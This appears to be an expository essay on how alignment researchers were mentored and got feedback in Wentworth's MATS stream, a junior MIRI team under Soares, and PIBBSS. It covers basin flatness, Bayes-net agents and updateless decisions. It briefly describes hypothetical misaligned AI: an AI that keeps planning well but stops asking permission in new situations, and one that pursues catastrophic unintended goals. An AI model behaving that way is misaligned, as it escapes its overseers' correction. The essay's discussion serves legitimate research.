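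### How Wentworth judges a plan

Wentworth set out the standards behind his verdicts in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), which drew on an earlier round of feedback sessions. He estimates that these standards capture about 80% of what makes a project valuable.

Wentworth thinks the most important principle for most new researchers is to tackle the hard parts of alignment directly. He believes people in the field mostly look for clever ways around them, such as leaving them to a future AI. A project also needs an intuitive story about what the researcher expects to find, because without one, experiments turn into a catalogue of patterns. The main work is then to operationalize the story by finding precise definitions that make the argument correct and useful.

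Wentworth also warns against deciding too early which parts of a system matter. Someone who studies only the connections in a neural network may miss concepts that the network stores as patterns across many neurons. He wants researchers to study a system's internals as well as its behavior.

Fellows can apply much of this without Wentworth. The exception is the first principle, because whether a project avoids the hard parts depends on what the hard parts are. For Wentworth they are mostly things like understanding agency and what happens inside neural networks. A fellow who sees the problem differently can't use the principle as a neutral test. Wentworth expects people who aren't already convinced of it to need to learn it the hard way.

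Some readers objected. One asked what to do if a hard part turns out to be impossible, and warned that researchers can become so attached to a neat definition that they stop noticing what it leaves out. Another, without running an experiment, found a gap in an intuitive story that Wentworth had offered as an example to follow, and on which a project was already under way. According to the story, modular networks should sit in broad, flat regions because each module can change internally in many ways without affecting the network's behavior. The reader pointed out that one could say the same of a network that is a single big module, so the story doesn't show that modularity makes the region any broader. Someone conceded the point in a reply.

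In summer 2022 Wentworth put his fellows into teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who helps the others make vague ideas clear and writes up the results. He reasons that very few possible theories are both true and useful, so finding one takes a great deal of information. Experiments can supply it, but only to someone who knows what to look at, so he pairs people who are good at theory with people who are good at experiments. He also prefers experiments that give a rich view of a system, since the answer to a yes-or-no question gives at most one bit. The exercise on designing such experiments relied heavily on Wentworth telling each group how well its idea fit. He found theorists the hardest of the three to recognize, especially since most aspiring theorists are not very good at explaining things.

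Wentworth did not think a summer was enough to produce researchers with skills like his own. The training lasted three weeks, and he estimated that he would need more like a year. They would need far more technical knowledge, and practice on problems that had stumped everyone else. He had spent at least a month on each of several such problems, including the Collatz conjecture and factoring large integers quickly. He thinks this practice teaches people, among other things, to find some way of getting feedback from the world early. Participants told him they found the workshops valuable, but he had no idea whether the workshops taught lasting skills.

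### One question for every team

For the research sprint in July 2022, Wentworth gave every team the same problem. It began with an intuitive argument that training should favor compression. If a network compresses its training data, it needs fewer of its weights to store the data. The other weights can then vary without raising the error much, so the network sits in a broad basin, which training is more likely to find than a narrow one. The teams had to define precisely what it means for a network to "use" some of its weights, or for two networks to use the same representation. Wentworth wanted definitions that they could test on a trained network, extend to very different systems and use in a proof.

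One team spent eight days on the problem and reported its results in *Broad Basins and Data Compression* (2022). The team trained very small networks, 150 times for each size, and counted the directions in which the error stayed almost flat. It expected most runs to end in basins with the maximum number of flat directions, but the most common number was a little lower, and the maximum became rarer as the networks grew wider. The team suggested several explanations and wrote that probably none of its progress was new to people who had studied the area. A commenter suggested another explanation, that the width of a basin's walls matters as well as the size of its floor.

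Another team expected two networks trained on the same task to share a "skeleton" of essential weights. *Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge* (Udell, Park and NickyP, 2022) describes training two networks to classify photographs, removing the smallest weights, and comparing their responses to handwritten digits, which neither had seen before. If the networks had been converging on one skeleton, their responses should have grown more alike, but they did not. In one of only two comments on the post, Charlie Steiner pointed out that a network could build a different solution out of its unused neurons and gradually switch to it. Park replied that this could happen, though it undercuts the reason for expecting a single skeleton.

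Both teams learned within two weeks that a prediction had failed, much faster than anyone could expect in agent foundations, but they did not learn why. Udell and colleagues could say only that at least one of two premises was wrong. A third team realized after its experiment that it had used rough proxies for both its theory and the predicted result, so the outcome was hard to interpret. A mentor can help by catching a poorly designed experiment before the team runs it, or by suggesting which premise to doubt first.

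How flat regions relate to compression was a good question to ask. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) studies it using singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many settings of the parameters work equally well. The paper finds that how far a model can be compressed depends most on this redundancy and less on the curvature measured by the Hessian.

A model with one weight, w, illustrates the difference. If the error is w², it stays below 0.0001 only while w is within 0.01 of zero. If the error is w⁴, w can be up to 0.1 from zero, so one can store it less precisely. But the Hessian of w⁴ at zero is zero, as it would be if the weight had no effect. A method that counts flat directions with the Hessian, as the first team's did, cannot distinguish a w⁴ error from a weight that has no effect. Two weeks was very little time to discover this and work out a replacement.

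### Longer projects

Fellows who continued after the sprint spent the rest of the summer on longer projects, and some later joined a junior team under Nate Soares at MIRI. One group began by arguing in a shared document about which problem was most central, then published an edited version as *The Core of the Alignment Problem is* (2022). In it, they made the case for ten candidates and settled on distribution shift, the problem of getting an AI to keep pursuing the right goal in situations unlike its training.

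A commenter thought the summaries were quite good but corrected several points. For example, the fellows had used "crux" for any statement that supports a view, but a crux is a statement that would probably change one's mind about the view if it proved false. They had also described corrigibility as finding the right utility function, and the commenter doubted that a good account would take that form. The fellows accepted both points and explained that they had taken the utility function framing from a MIRI paper. A newcomer working alone could easily have kept both mistakes for a long time.

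*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), by three fellows, is more ambitious. It assumes that the first very capable AI will have a separate model of the world and will search for actions that score well according to a utility function. The fellows wanted to find a human operator inside that world model, infer what the operator values, and give the AI those values as its goal. They simplified an existing proposal by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, and said openly that their version was much less rigorous. For each utility function U that the operator might have, they start with a weight of roughly:

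2^(−K(U)) ÷ (chance that a random policy does at least as well by U as the operator does)

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. The formula favors goals that are simple and that the operator pursues well. If only one random policy in 1,024 would do as well as the operator as measured by U, U's weight increases by a factor of 1,024, which offsets ten extra bits of complexity.

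The fellows implemented this for a very small example, but for a real system they did not know how to identify the operator, or any other computation, inside a neural network's model of the world. They listed objections to their own plan, answered some and conceded others, and ended by saying how each of them had changed their mind. One now saw the inner alignment problem from *Risks from Learned Optimization* as the main difficulty with the approach rather than a side issue. Another no longer expected powerful AI to have the architecture that the whole proposal assumed. Both changes came from working through the objections, and they concerned whether the formula would help, not whether it contained an error. The third fellow concluded that definitions like theirs needed more empirical tests, especially ones that would carry over to neural networks.

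## Nate Soares and a junior team at MIRI, 2022 to 2023

Wentworth thought he would need about a year, not a few weeks, to train researchers with skills like his. A small team at MIRI had about that long with Nate Soares, who was MIRI's executive director for most of the project. Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa started in September 2022. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined from MATS around January 2023. According to MATS, Larsen had spent the previous summer in Wentworth's stream. Jeremy Gillen joined in May 2023.

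The members described the project in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a public dialogue that Kwa began that September with two interviewers who go by Bird Concept and Raemon. Gillen, Hebbar and Barnett added their own accounts, and Soares replied after skimming the dialogue. They agree on most of the events but disagree about how valuable the year was.

None of the members had much experience. Barnett had a master's degree, but in physics. Nobody else had done more than a year and a half of research, and many had only been through MATS.

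Soares and Hebbar also recruited through MATS in autumn 2022 and tested whether applicants could express their ideas concretely. *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* lists both as mentors, and applicants to their streams had to answer research questions that Hebbar had written. *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* (2022) reproduces the questions. In one, the applicant has a computer with unlimited speed and memory and must describe an AI that will maximize the amount of diamond in the universe. The instructions call for detailed pseudocode because "verbal descriptions often hide the true difficulty of specifying a component".

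An applicant might define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and tell the AI to count them. But the AI will use whatever program best predicts its observations, and that program might describe the world as quantum fields, with no variable for carbon atoms. The counting function would then have nothing to count. Applicants also had to hand in their failed ideas and every difficulty they noticed.

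### A goal that moved

The team's first goal was to explain the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for a point at which an AI's capabilities carry over to new situations but its alignment does not. For example, an AI might learn in training to plan well and to ask permission before acting. In an unfamiliar setting, its planning would keep improving because bad plans fail, but nothing comparable would correct it if it stopped asking permission. Kwa came to see the sharp left turn as an observation and a claim rather than a well-defined failure. The observation is that capabilities sometimes generalize farther than alignment under certain conditions, and the claim is that practical designs for advanced AI will probably meet those conditions.

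Barnett remembers hoping to write the equivalent of *Risks from Learned Optimization* on this subject. The team took existing alignment proposals and asked how each would fail and how to get around the failure. Barnett thinks this had some success but was not exceptional, because the team did not yet understand the sharp left turn or why Soares expected it. So they set out to understand Soares's whole view of the problem. Barnett's summary of that view, admittedly a caricature, is that nobody can foresee how a proposal will fail without first understanding cognition. By the end, the team was studying idealized forms of "consequentialist cognition", or thought that selects actions for their results.

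Later, Soares seemed to believe that understanding cognition had been the goal from the start. Barnett doesn't remember it that way, and thinks the team would have chosen better problems early on if it had known. He guesses that Soares didn't tell them because he wanted to test their research taste by seeing whether they would find a good direction themselves, or because he thinks telling people what to do goes badly. Barnett considers the first reason partly fair but would have liked to know about the test. Fellows learn nothing from such a test until someone tells them how they did.

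Barnett felt a sudden improvement around June 2023, when the team finally understood what Soares wanted from it and began learning more of his specific research methods, but by then it was "too little, too late". The team never wrote its paper on the sharp left turn. Kwa used to find Soares's original post on the subject vague and confusing. He says it now seems perfectly natural to him, though he puts the chance that it is basically true at under 80%. The year of mentorship taught him to understand Soares's view of the problem but gave him little evidence on whether it was right.

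### Where the feedback failed

Kwa thinks the project had too few concrete problems and no clear account of how its results would help, which left it with "a severe lack of feedback loops". The team usually looked at a problem, decided it was intractable or irrelevant, and dropped it after a few days to a few months. Kwa felt that they learned very little from the directions they abandoned. He now believes that some fields are harder than others because it is difficult to find an approach that is both tractable and relevant, and work that lacks either quality is useless.

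Soares talked with the team for about four hours a day in one week out of every six, or roughly 170 hours a year, assuming five-day weeks. A commenter in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience* puts the total at over 200. Few newcomers to theory get so much of an experienced researcher's time. But if the team made a mistake just after one of these weeks, Soares might not notice for more than a month. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares said that would be more taxing for him.

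According to Kwa, Soares would state very surprising views about alignment in these conversations as if they were obvious, without really explaining them. He also used analogies that Kwa found unhelpful. When some of the team's early proposals involved training an AI to have a property that would make it safer, Soares replied that someone could train Kwa to predict Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, and Kwa still wouldn't be able to beat grandmasters. The objection is a good one, since a player who predicts most of Carlsen's moves can still lose the game by getting one wrong, and an AI may similarly learn a safety property too poorly for it to help.

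When Soares thought someone had misunderstood, he became visibly distressed, and Kwa believes this taught the team to express less disagreement. In *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience*, Soares himself guesses that an onlooker would have found him "sad and pained", talking quietly and struggling to choose his words. Kwa disagreed with him on many points and thought discussion might bring him around on about a third of them, but he was afraid to raise them all. So he could not find out which third, and Soares never heard some of the objections.

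Secrecy made Soares's judgement even harder to examine. He kept most of his detailed models from the team because he thought the models were close to insights that could make AI more capable. He believed the team could do good work without them if it was good at research, and that its chance of success was too low to justify the risk of sharing them. So when he thought a direction was unpromising, the team could not always see his reasoning, let alone check it.

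The team also had trouble getting feedback from anyone else. By Kwa's account, members needed Soares's approval to share his ideas outside the group. They could share their own ideas, but because they were there to learn Soares's way of thinking, they would first have had to work out which of their ideas came from which of his. This discouraged them from sharing anything. Kwa now thinks the team had too little evidence of danger to justify such caution, and could have worked in public until it started getting impressive results. He is not sure that seeing all of Soares's models would have made the project succeed. Gillen found the rules basically reasonable.

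Kwa's side projects show how easily a mentor's opinion can fail to reach a mentee. Kwa was frustrated by the lack of concrete problems, so he asked Soares what research outside the main direction Soares would approve of, and they came up with two ideas. One was to build a system with inspectable workings that could solve Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. The other was to understand how neural networks transfer style, such as when they redraw a photograph as a Van Gogh. Kwa worked on these on and off for a few months without much progress. When he went back for advice, Soares said he had never been very excited about either idea and did not see their relevance, but had thought they might not be totally useless if Kwa was excited about them.

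Soares remembers these exchanges a little differently. Kwa kept asking whether he could learn the abstract skills Soares talked about by studying a small language model, and Soares kept answering that this would be nice but he didn't see how. He told Kwa to try a project if he felt he had something to learn from it. Soares was trying to teach a method of following one's own curiosity and learning from the results. He adds that he would have been doing such experiments himself if he had seen a way to solve alignment through them. Both accounts can be true, because Soares was giving permission and Kwa seems to have taken it as a judgement that the projects were relevant. Barnett also thinks the team often lost several months to work that Soares did not find promising, and that this was avoidable.

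Late in the project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. He pointed out many problems with the research and its rationale, and Kwa says he would have left earlier if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas were not different enough from those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to be left. Shlegeris could give this feedback on whether the project was worth doing without seeing any of Soares's private models, because he only needed to know what other people had already tried.

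The team had made some effort to find that out. Part of its work was on symbolic AI, the older tradition of programs that reason with explicit rules. It studied modern programs that search for a way to make a long logical formula true, and members wrote one from scratch. When such a program runs into a contradiction, it works out which of its guesses caused it and records a rule against repeating them. Kwa thinks the team should have looked at more descendants of symbolic AI. He had also joined partly because he hoped Soares understood failures that everyone else was neglecting, but the Alignment Research Center, another theory group, turned out to be thinking about them already.

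### What the others made of it

Gillen disagreed with the mood of Kwa's account. He wrote that he had learned more in the past six months than in any other part of his life. He agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, and he estimated that poor communication with Soares had slowed it by a factor of about two. But he called the advice on research methods in the last few months "incredibly valuable". Soares would look at the team's work, point out where it was going wrong, and explain how to recognize similar mistakes in future.

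Some of the difference is probably due to timing. Kwa cut back to quarter-time in March 2023, Gillen arrived in May, and the improvement Barnett describes came in June. Kwa was there full-time during the worst period, while Gillen's stay covered the period when the team and Soares had begun to understand each other. Kwa also says that Gillen and Hebbar had more meetings with Soares than he did.

Barnett places himself between the two. He was disappointed by the lack of progress but felt much better at thinking about alignment than a year before, and could now often predict how Soares would say a proposal would fail. He doubted that anyone could learn this picture of the problem from MIRI's published work alone. In the later discussion, he credits most of what he learned to Soares and says he would probably join again. Being able to anticipate Soares's objections gives a researcher fast feedback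 on relevance if Soares is right, but leads them to discard good ideas more quickly if he is wrong. Barnett saw this, and was stepping back to work out what he actually believed and whether to turn to communication and politics.

Hebbar wrote the least. He was still working on a direction he had started around the end of June, and he says it definitely wouldn't have happened without Soares's mentoring. Unlike Kwa, he did not feel short of concrete problems. He was nowhere near stating his problem formally, but he had enough sense of its "spirit" to work on it. He added that someone can have this sense without being able to pass it on, and that colleagues would then also be unable to check whether the work was going well.

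Soares replied that the dialogue lacked context and that he had not offered to mentor a team. As he remembers it, Hebbar showed him some attempts to think concretely about the sharp left turn, which he found unpersuasive but more concrete than most. Hebbar then suggested that Soares mentor him and some friends. Soares was happy to provide money but reluctant to give much of his own attention, so they settled for intermittent attention as a "sad/grudging shot". He gave Hebbar a budget to hire people and expected to work with Hebbar alone. Over the following months, the others joined the calls until Soares was giving feedback on everyone's work. Kwa's EA Forum profile is consistent with this account, since it describes the group as Hebbar's team.

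Kwa knew that Soares's time would be limited, but he says that learning Soares's style and views, and betting on them, was "the entire point of the project". Kwa thinks that without Soares they would have been ordinary junior researchers with very little chance in such a hard field. The team therefore relied on Soares alone for its sense of what mattered, although he had agreed to much less than that. MIRI's new research manager later wrote that new researchers would report to her by default, and that anyone who worked with Soares would start with a trial period and have someone else to go to with problems.

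One public product came out soon afterwards. In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) argue that AI systems able to automate large scientific projects will pursue unintended and catastrophic goals if developers build them with current methods. They write that such projects require overcoming new and varied obstacles, and that an AI able to do this will be well described as acting to achieve goals. The paper offers a conceptual argument, not a new theory of cognition, but outsiders finally had something they could read and criticize.

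### An agent that saw no reason to look

Gillen described in detail one example of the work going fairly well. He wanted the simplest model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal means, which is the difficulty in the diamond question. In Solomonoff's ideal learner, every hypothesis is a separate program, so a goal defined in terms of one program may mean nothing in another. Gillen started instead with a Bayes net, a set of variables with probabilities that link each variable to those it depends on. Different models of the world can then share variables, and the agent can replace one part of its model with a more detailed one without changing the rest.

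Suppose, to make up a small case, that an agent's goal is a warm room. Its first model has two variables, the heater and the warmth of the room, and gives a 70% chance that turning on the heater will make the room warm. Then it learns about a window, which is closed 75% of the time. The heater works 90% of the time with the window closed and 10% with it open:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

The model is now more detailed, but "the room is warm" is still the same variable, so the goal still means the same thing.

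Barnett then noticed that Gillen's agent didn't seem able to plan to acquire evidence. In the made-up case, add a stove that warms the room 60% of the time whether or not the window is open, and let the agent use only one of the two. If it doesn't check the window, it should use the heater and succeed 70% of the time. If it checks first, it can use the heater when the window is closed and the stove when it is open:

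0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.825

Checking is worthwhile, but an agent that compares fixed lists of actions will never discover this. It will give "check the window, then use the heater" a 70% chance and "check the window, then use the stove" a 60% chance, so checking appears to add nothing. To get the right answer, the agent has to model its own future planning and expect to choose later, using what it has seen.

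With one window, a designer can write out both cases. With 20 yes-or-no observations there are more than a million cases, and the future agent may also have thought of options that the present one has not. The agent then has to trust decisions that it cannot work out in advance. MIRI calls this problem Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and had been studying it for years. Logical induction is also relevant, because an agent that has not yet computed its future decision still needs sensible probabilities for it. Gillen and the team found a reason for this earlier work without looking for one.

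They did nearly all of this on paper, though most versions were small enough to program. Gillen describes a cycle in which a vague confusion leads to a basic model, a more concrete version reveals a flaw, and fixing the flaw leads to the next model. Flaws tended to look small and easy to patch until he tried to patch them in a tiny, fully concrete version. Some remained unsolved, and he doesn't think the work produced any insight that was new to other people.

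Still, the theory produced its own feedback here. The agent had to be able to gather evidence, and a colleague could see from the model that it couldn't, without asking Soares. This was mostly feedback on correctness. The exercise also gave weak evidence of relevance, because it led to a problem that others had reached before. But Gillen was working at MIRI with a MIRI mentor, so it is not very surprising that he arrived at one of MIRI's problems, and nothing in the exercise tests whether real AI systems resemble an agent built on a Bayes net.

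### Was the work too hard to learn from?

Gillen found Kwa's frustration about concrete problems odd. He thought that turning a vague confusion into a concrete problem was a large part of the skill they were there to learn, and that they had succeeded at it quite a few times. Kwa answered that people who want to get better at something should practise on tasks where they succeed at least half the time, and that the team had been choosing problems too hard for that.

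Kwa found the skill easier to describe than to acquire. As he understood Soares's method, a researcher finds a conflict between an intuition that something is possible and an intuition that it is impossible, then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict disappears. Kwa tentatively offers the history of decision theory as an example. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone. A second box holds a thousand dollars. Whatever the predictor has done, taking both boxes gives a thousand dollars more than taking only the closed one, so a standard principle of rational choice recommends taking both. Yet players who take both almost always leave with a thousand dollars, while those who take only the closed box almost always leave with a million. Trying to resolve this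 conflict helped people at MIRI and elsewhere develop new decision theories.

Kwa felt fairly competent at the second step, the mathematics and the test cases, but says he never learned the first. For practice, the team tried to resolve the problem of free will. In one example, a driver passing a cliff feels able to swerve off it, but in a deterministic universe could not have done so. Kwa saw only an ambiguity in the word "could", and no exciting conflict to explore. He found his teammates' intuitions either dumb or inscrutable.

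There is a simple argument for Kwa's rule. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, then finding out whether it succeeded provides this many bits of information on average:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is one bit when p is 50%, about 0.47 when p is 10%, and only 0.08 when p is 1%, so someone who nearly always fails learns little from failing again. But the formula covers only the final verdict. Gillen's agent failed, and the failure showed which part was missing. A failure teaches more when the attempt got as far as a model that could fail in a particular way. Many directions the team dropped as intractable or irrelevant probably never got that far.

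That supports Gillen's view that making problems concrete is the skill that matters most. It also supports Kwa's complaint, since newcomers who can't yet make problems concrete get almost no feedback while they try. Gillen says building a concrete model was his main bottleneck, and that a bigger stock of toy models would have helped. His plans for the following months were close to what Kwa recommends. He wanted to gain experience on problems similar to the team's, including "relatively easy types of self reference", partly to test his competence and learn when to give up. Raemon suggested designing a curriculum for deconfusion. It could use puzzles that have already been resolved, such as how an agent can plan to look at a window. Students would still have to make the problem concrete, but could compare their result with a known answer.

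The experience of six people who joined at different times cannot settle the question, but Kwa's later work offers another comparison. He wanted projects with better feedback loops, preferably in interpretability or in methods for controlling AI systems, and in November 2023 he began recording his work almost daily. *Thomas Kwa's research journal* describes a project to make a Go-playing network choose the worst possible move, to study how it plans. Early results looked promising, but after about 14 days of work he displayed the moves and found that the network was just playing in one of two corners. He was annoyed not to have checked sooner, but he knew what had gone wrong and how to change the next run.

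The journal also contains some theory. Kwa had been trying to extend a result on Goodhart's law, and one evening he and a colleague found a counterexample to a proposed extension. The counterexample gave him feedback as quickly as an experiment could have.

He still needed other people to judge whether his work was relevant. He had been developing ways to find the parts of a network responsible for a task, partly in the hope of removing dangerous abilities. After discussing this with Shlegeris in late November, he thought that if he wanted to remove abilities, he should perhaps work on that directly. This time he heard the criticism about two weeks after starting the journal.

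## PIBBSS: researchers from other sciences paired with alignment mentors

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits people who can already do research, mostly doctoral students or postdocs in fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics and philosophy. Most of the junior team at MIRI, by contrast, had little research experience and were learning to do research while also learning what mattered in alignment. Each PIBBSS fellow works on a project for about three months, usually with a mentor from AI alignment. The fellow brings the methods of a science that studies intelligent behavior in nature, and the mentor knows which questions in AI safety those methods might help with.

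In principle, this pairing also divides up the feedback. A neuroscientist can usually tell whether an argument in neuroscience holds, and needs a mentor mainly to judge whether it is relevant to alignment. One fellow from 2023 valued getting "feedback on both the details and the overall value of my work". But a mentor may not be able to check an argument from evolutionary biology, and a biologist new to alignment can't easily check the mentor's view of what the field needs, so each has to take some of the other's claims on trust.

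Mentors learned from fellows too. One reported learning a fellow's theorem that (weak) reflective stability is equivalent to dynamic consistency. The first roughly means that an agent doesn't want to change how it makes decisions, and the second means that it sticks to the plan it made earlier.

### The first three summers

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Mentors | 14 | 11 | at least 9 |
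| Time together | two retreats, optional office in Prague | two retreats, six weeks in Prague | one retreat, three months in London |

The first fellowship, in 2022, had 121 applicants and accepted 20. Six of the 20 had almost no previous exposure to AI risk, and another ten knew about it but had not followed the technical discussion. A six-week reading group introduced them to the subject before the summer.

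The organizers judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows made interesting progress on promising research, but they were less happy with how little of it was available to read. They suspected one cause was that fellows with academic careers aimed for journal papers, which take much longer than forum posts and so delay criticism from other researchers. When a reader asked why they had not linked to this progress, one organizer answered that much of the work was still unpublished because some fellows wanted to develop their ideas further, some were checking whether publishing would be dangerous, and some projects were mainly meant to inform the mentor's own research. Outsiders therefore had little way to check the estimate of 6 to 10 at that point.

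The organizers also compared projects by subject. Slightly more than half were about agent foundations, complex systems or digital minds, and roughly half of those gained momentum. Projects that tried to apply another science to today's machine learning had more mixed results, and their mentors were less excited about them afterwards. The organizers' explanation is that a philosopher who works on decision theory already shares most of the vocabulary of agent foundations, while a biologist applying evolutionary theory to a neural network first has to work out what in the network corresponds to what in evolution. The fellows who managed this tended to already know some machine learning.

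This may be right, but momentum is a weak measure of progress. A project in agent foundations can keep going for a long time because no test stops it, while someone who applies a biological idea to a real network may find out within weeks that it doesn't work.

For 2023 the organizers chose more experienced fellows, averaging about three more years of research, and required written reports at the start, middle and end. Each report covered the research goal, the plan, progress so far, a "theory of change" (how the results would make AI safer) and a "pre-mortem" (imagining that the project has failed and asking why) (Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić, *Retrospective*, 2024). Fellows had to explain three times why their work was relevant, and the organizers gave feedback on drafts.

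Written output improved. According to the project list, only one of the 18 fellows submitted nothing in writing. About 170 people visited the closing symposium. Ammann and Nešić give the reports some of the credit, but the fellows were also more senior and spent six weeks together in one office, so it is hard to say how much the reports contributed.

In 2024 the program moved to LISA, a shared office for AI safety researchers in London. The fellows were more senior again, and one, Yevgeny Liokumovich, was an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. The organizers saw more research that was ready to publish and more work on current AI systems.

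Mentors were mostly positive in both years with published survey figures. In 2022, 10 of the 14 mentors answered the survey, and eight said mentoring had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. In 2024, six of eight rated the project's outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher, and eight of nine said they were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again. However, these mentors were rating projects they had helped choose and guide, and PIBBSS published no ratings by outside reviewers.

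### Fellows who had no mentor

A handful of the 2023 fellows worked on their own projects without a mentor. Ammann and Nešić don't give an exact number, but most of the 11 mentors had one fellow and some had two. If two to five mentors had a second fellow, 13 to 16 fellows had mentors and two to five did not.

The organizers did this only when they were excited about the proposed research and had enough evidence that the person could work independently. Afterwards they thought it had "essentially worked well" and could partly relieve the shortage of mentors.

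This does not show that mentors are unnecessary, because the organizers had picked these fellows for their ability to work without one. The organizers had also already judged the research worth doing, which is the judgement a newcomer most needs from a mentor, so the fellows started the summer with a good deal of feedback on relevance. They also had the three reports, occasional meetings with the organizers, and colleagues in Prague.

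A more informative test would give mentors to a random half of the applicants who just missed the bar, then have someone who doesn't know who had a mentor read the results. Even that would provide little evidence with so few fellows. Ammann and Nešić don't name the unmentored fellows or report on their projects separately, so readers can't compare them even roughly with the rest of the cohort.

Some of the fellows who had mentors needed little guidance. One mentor said the project had gone about as well as possible "with very little effort from me". Another described weekly meetings in which the fellow mostly reported his findings, and the mentor encouraged him to continue and offered resources and introductions. A mentor may therefore be useful to an experienced researcher mainly for help choosing a problem at the start and for knowing whom to talk to. That would fit the organizers' experience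 in 2022, when fellows who had done little research had a harder time and would have benefited from more structure.

### Soto's search for an updateless algorithm

One project from 2023 shows that a theorist without an experiment can still get a lot of feedback from a list of requirements. Martín Soto was a graduate student in mathematical logic and had already been a fellow at MATS. At PIBBSS, Soto worked with Abram Demski of MIRI on algorithms for "logically updateless" decisions, according to *Martín Soto CV*.

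The problem starts with a game. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask the player for $100. If it lands tails, they give the player $1,000, but only if they predict that the player would have paid on heads. A player who has just seen heads gains nothing by paying. Before the toss, though, a binding promise to pay is worth:

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450

An ordinary decision-maker wants to make this promise before the toss, but if it hasn't made it, it refuses to pay after heads. An updateless decision-maker pays even without the promise, because it always follows the plan that looked best before it saw the coin.

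Another version replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. A player who hasn't computed the digit gives each answer a probability of 50%, and the same calculation favors paying if the digit turns out to be even. Once the player has computed that it is even, paying looks like a waste of $100. So the player has a reason not to learn the digit, even though knowing more mathematics is useful for almost everything else. Soto and Demski wanted an algorithm that could learn freely and still keep to the plans that had looked best before it learned.

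They had a list of properties that such an algorithm should have. Ammann and Nešić call these properties "hand-wavily defined", but Soto could still check each attempt against the list to see what was missing. The project also mapped which properties are mathematically possible and which conflict with each other.

The framework used logical induction, a procedure whose probabilities for unproven mathematical statements improve the longer it runs. In a version that readers discussed, an early stage with poor probabilities decides how to choose, and a later stage with better ones makes the choice. If the early stage runs too long, it will already have computed the digit of pi and will decide not to pay. If it stops too soon, its decision will rest on very poor probabilities for mathematical statements. One reader suggested adding an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early one. Soto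 replied that some of this had been tried in an appendix to the report, and that it protects against learning too much only by giving more power to a stage with even worse probabilities.

The finished algorithm had many of the desired properties but lacked some important ones. Soto came to think that the conflict between learning and sticking to earlier plans is fundamental. A short argument supports this view. Suppose an agent learns everything and then decides which facts to ignore. If that decision depends on the facts, the agent is already using them. If it doesn't, the agent gets no benefit from having learned them. Soto added that failing to find a solution is only weak evidence that none exists, and that the reasons for the failure matter more.

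This is good feedback on correctness, and it came within one summer. But the list could not show whether its properties were worth having. One reader, who called Soto's report "amazing, very helpful", saw the appeal of treating a digit of pi like a coin flip, but was so horrified by the consequences that giving up the idea seemed better. The reader proposed that agents should let their own calculations change their plans and be updateless only about what they observe. Such an agent would lose money in games about digits of pi, but it might rarely encounter one.

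Soto answered that bargaining can create equivalent situations. Suppose two rivals can each threaten the other. If one waits to see what the other will do and then adjusts, the other can exploit this by committing to a threat first. Even thinking hard about the rival can leave an agent open to this, so both may rush to commit before they have thought, and end up in a conflict that neither wanted. Daniel Kokotajlo had written about such races at MIRI's 2019 writing day. The reader replied that this example seemed to be better evidence that updateless reasoning can do harm than that agents need it. They disagreed about which situations real agents will face, which no calculation about the algorithm could settle.

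Demski kept working on related questions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results on when an agent will keep its own properties over time, including results for several versions of updateless decision theory. This is some evidence that a specialist found the subject worth more effort, though Demski was already committed to it before Soto arrived.

In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), Ryan Kidd of MATS explains a personal decision to give the program $25,000 and lists Soto's approach to decision theory among its highlights. But Kidd also says "I don't really know how to evaluate such research myself" and prefers to rely on experts, naming PIBBSS as well placed to supply that expertise. This outside endorsement is therefore not fully independent, because Kidd was relying on the judgement of the organization that had applied for the money.

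### Clarke's count of features

Matthew Clarke, a biomedical researcher in the 2024 cohort, studied sparse autoencoders, a tool for looking inside language models. At each step, a language model represents the text it is reading as a long list of numbers. A single number in the list usually responds to many unrelated things, so it is hard to interpret by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that rewrites the list as a sum:

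x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here x is the model's list of numbers, each d is a fixed pattern called a feature, and each a measures how strongly that feature is present. There may be tens of thousands of features, but training pushes almost all the a's to zero for any piece of text. Researchers hope that the few remaining features each stand for something a person can recognize, such as a weekday or a line of computer code.

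It is tempting to interpret the features one at a time, as if each were switched on or off independently of the others. Clarke checked whether they are. If two features, A and B, are independent, then:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

Suppose A is active on 1% of words and B on 2%. By chance, both would be active on about 200 words in a million. If both are active on 4,000, something links them, and someone who interprets each alone may miss what they represent together.

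Clarke found that the features are not independent. Their co-occurrence frequencies have a heavy tail, so some groups of features appear together far more often than most. The organizers thought this challenged basic assumptions about sparse autoencoders and suggested new directions for interpretability research.

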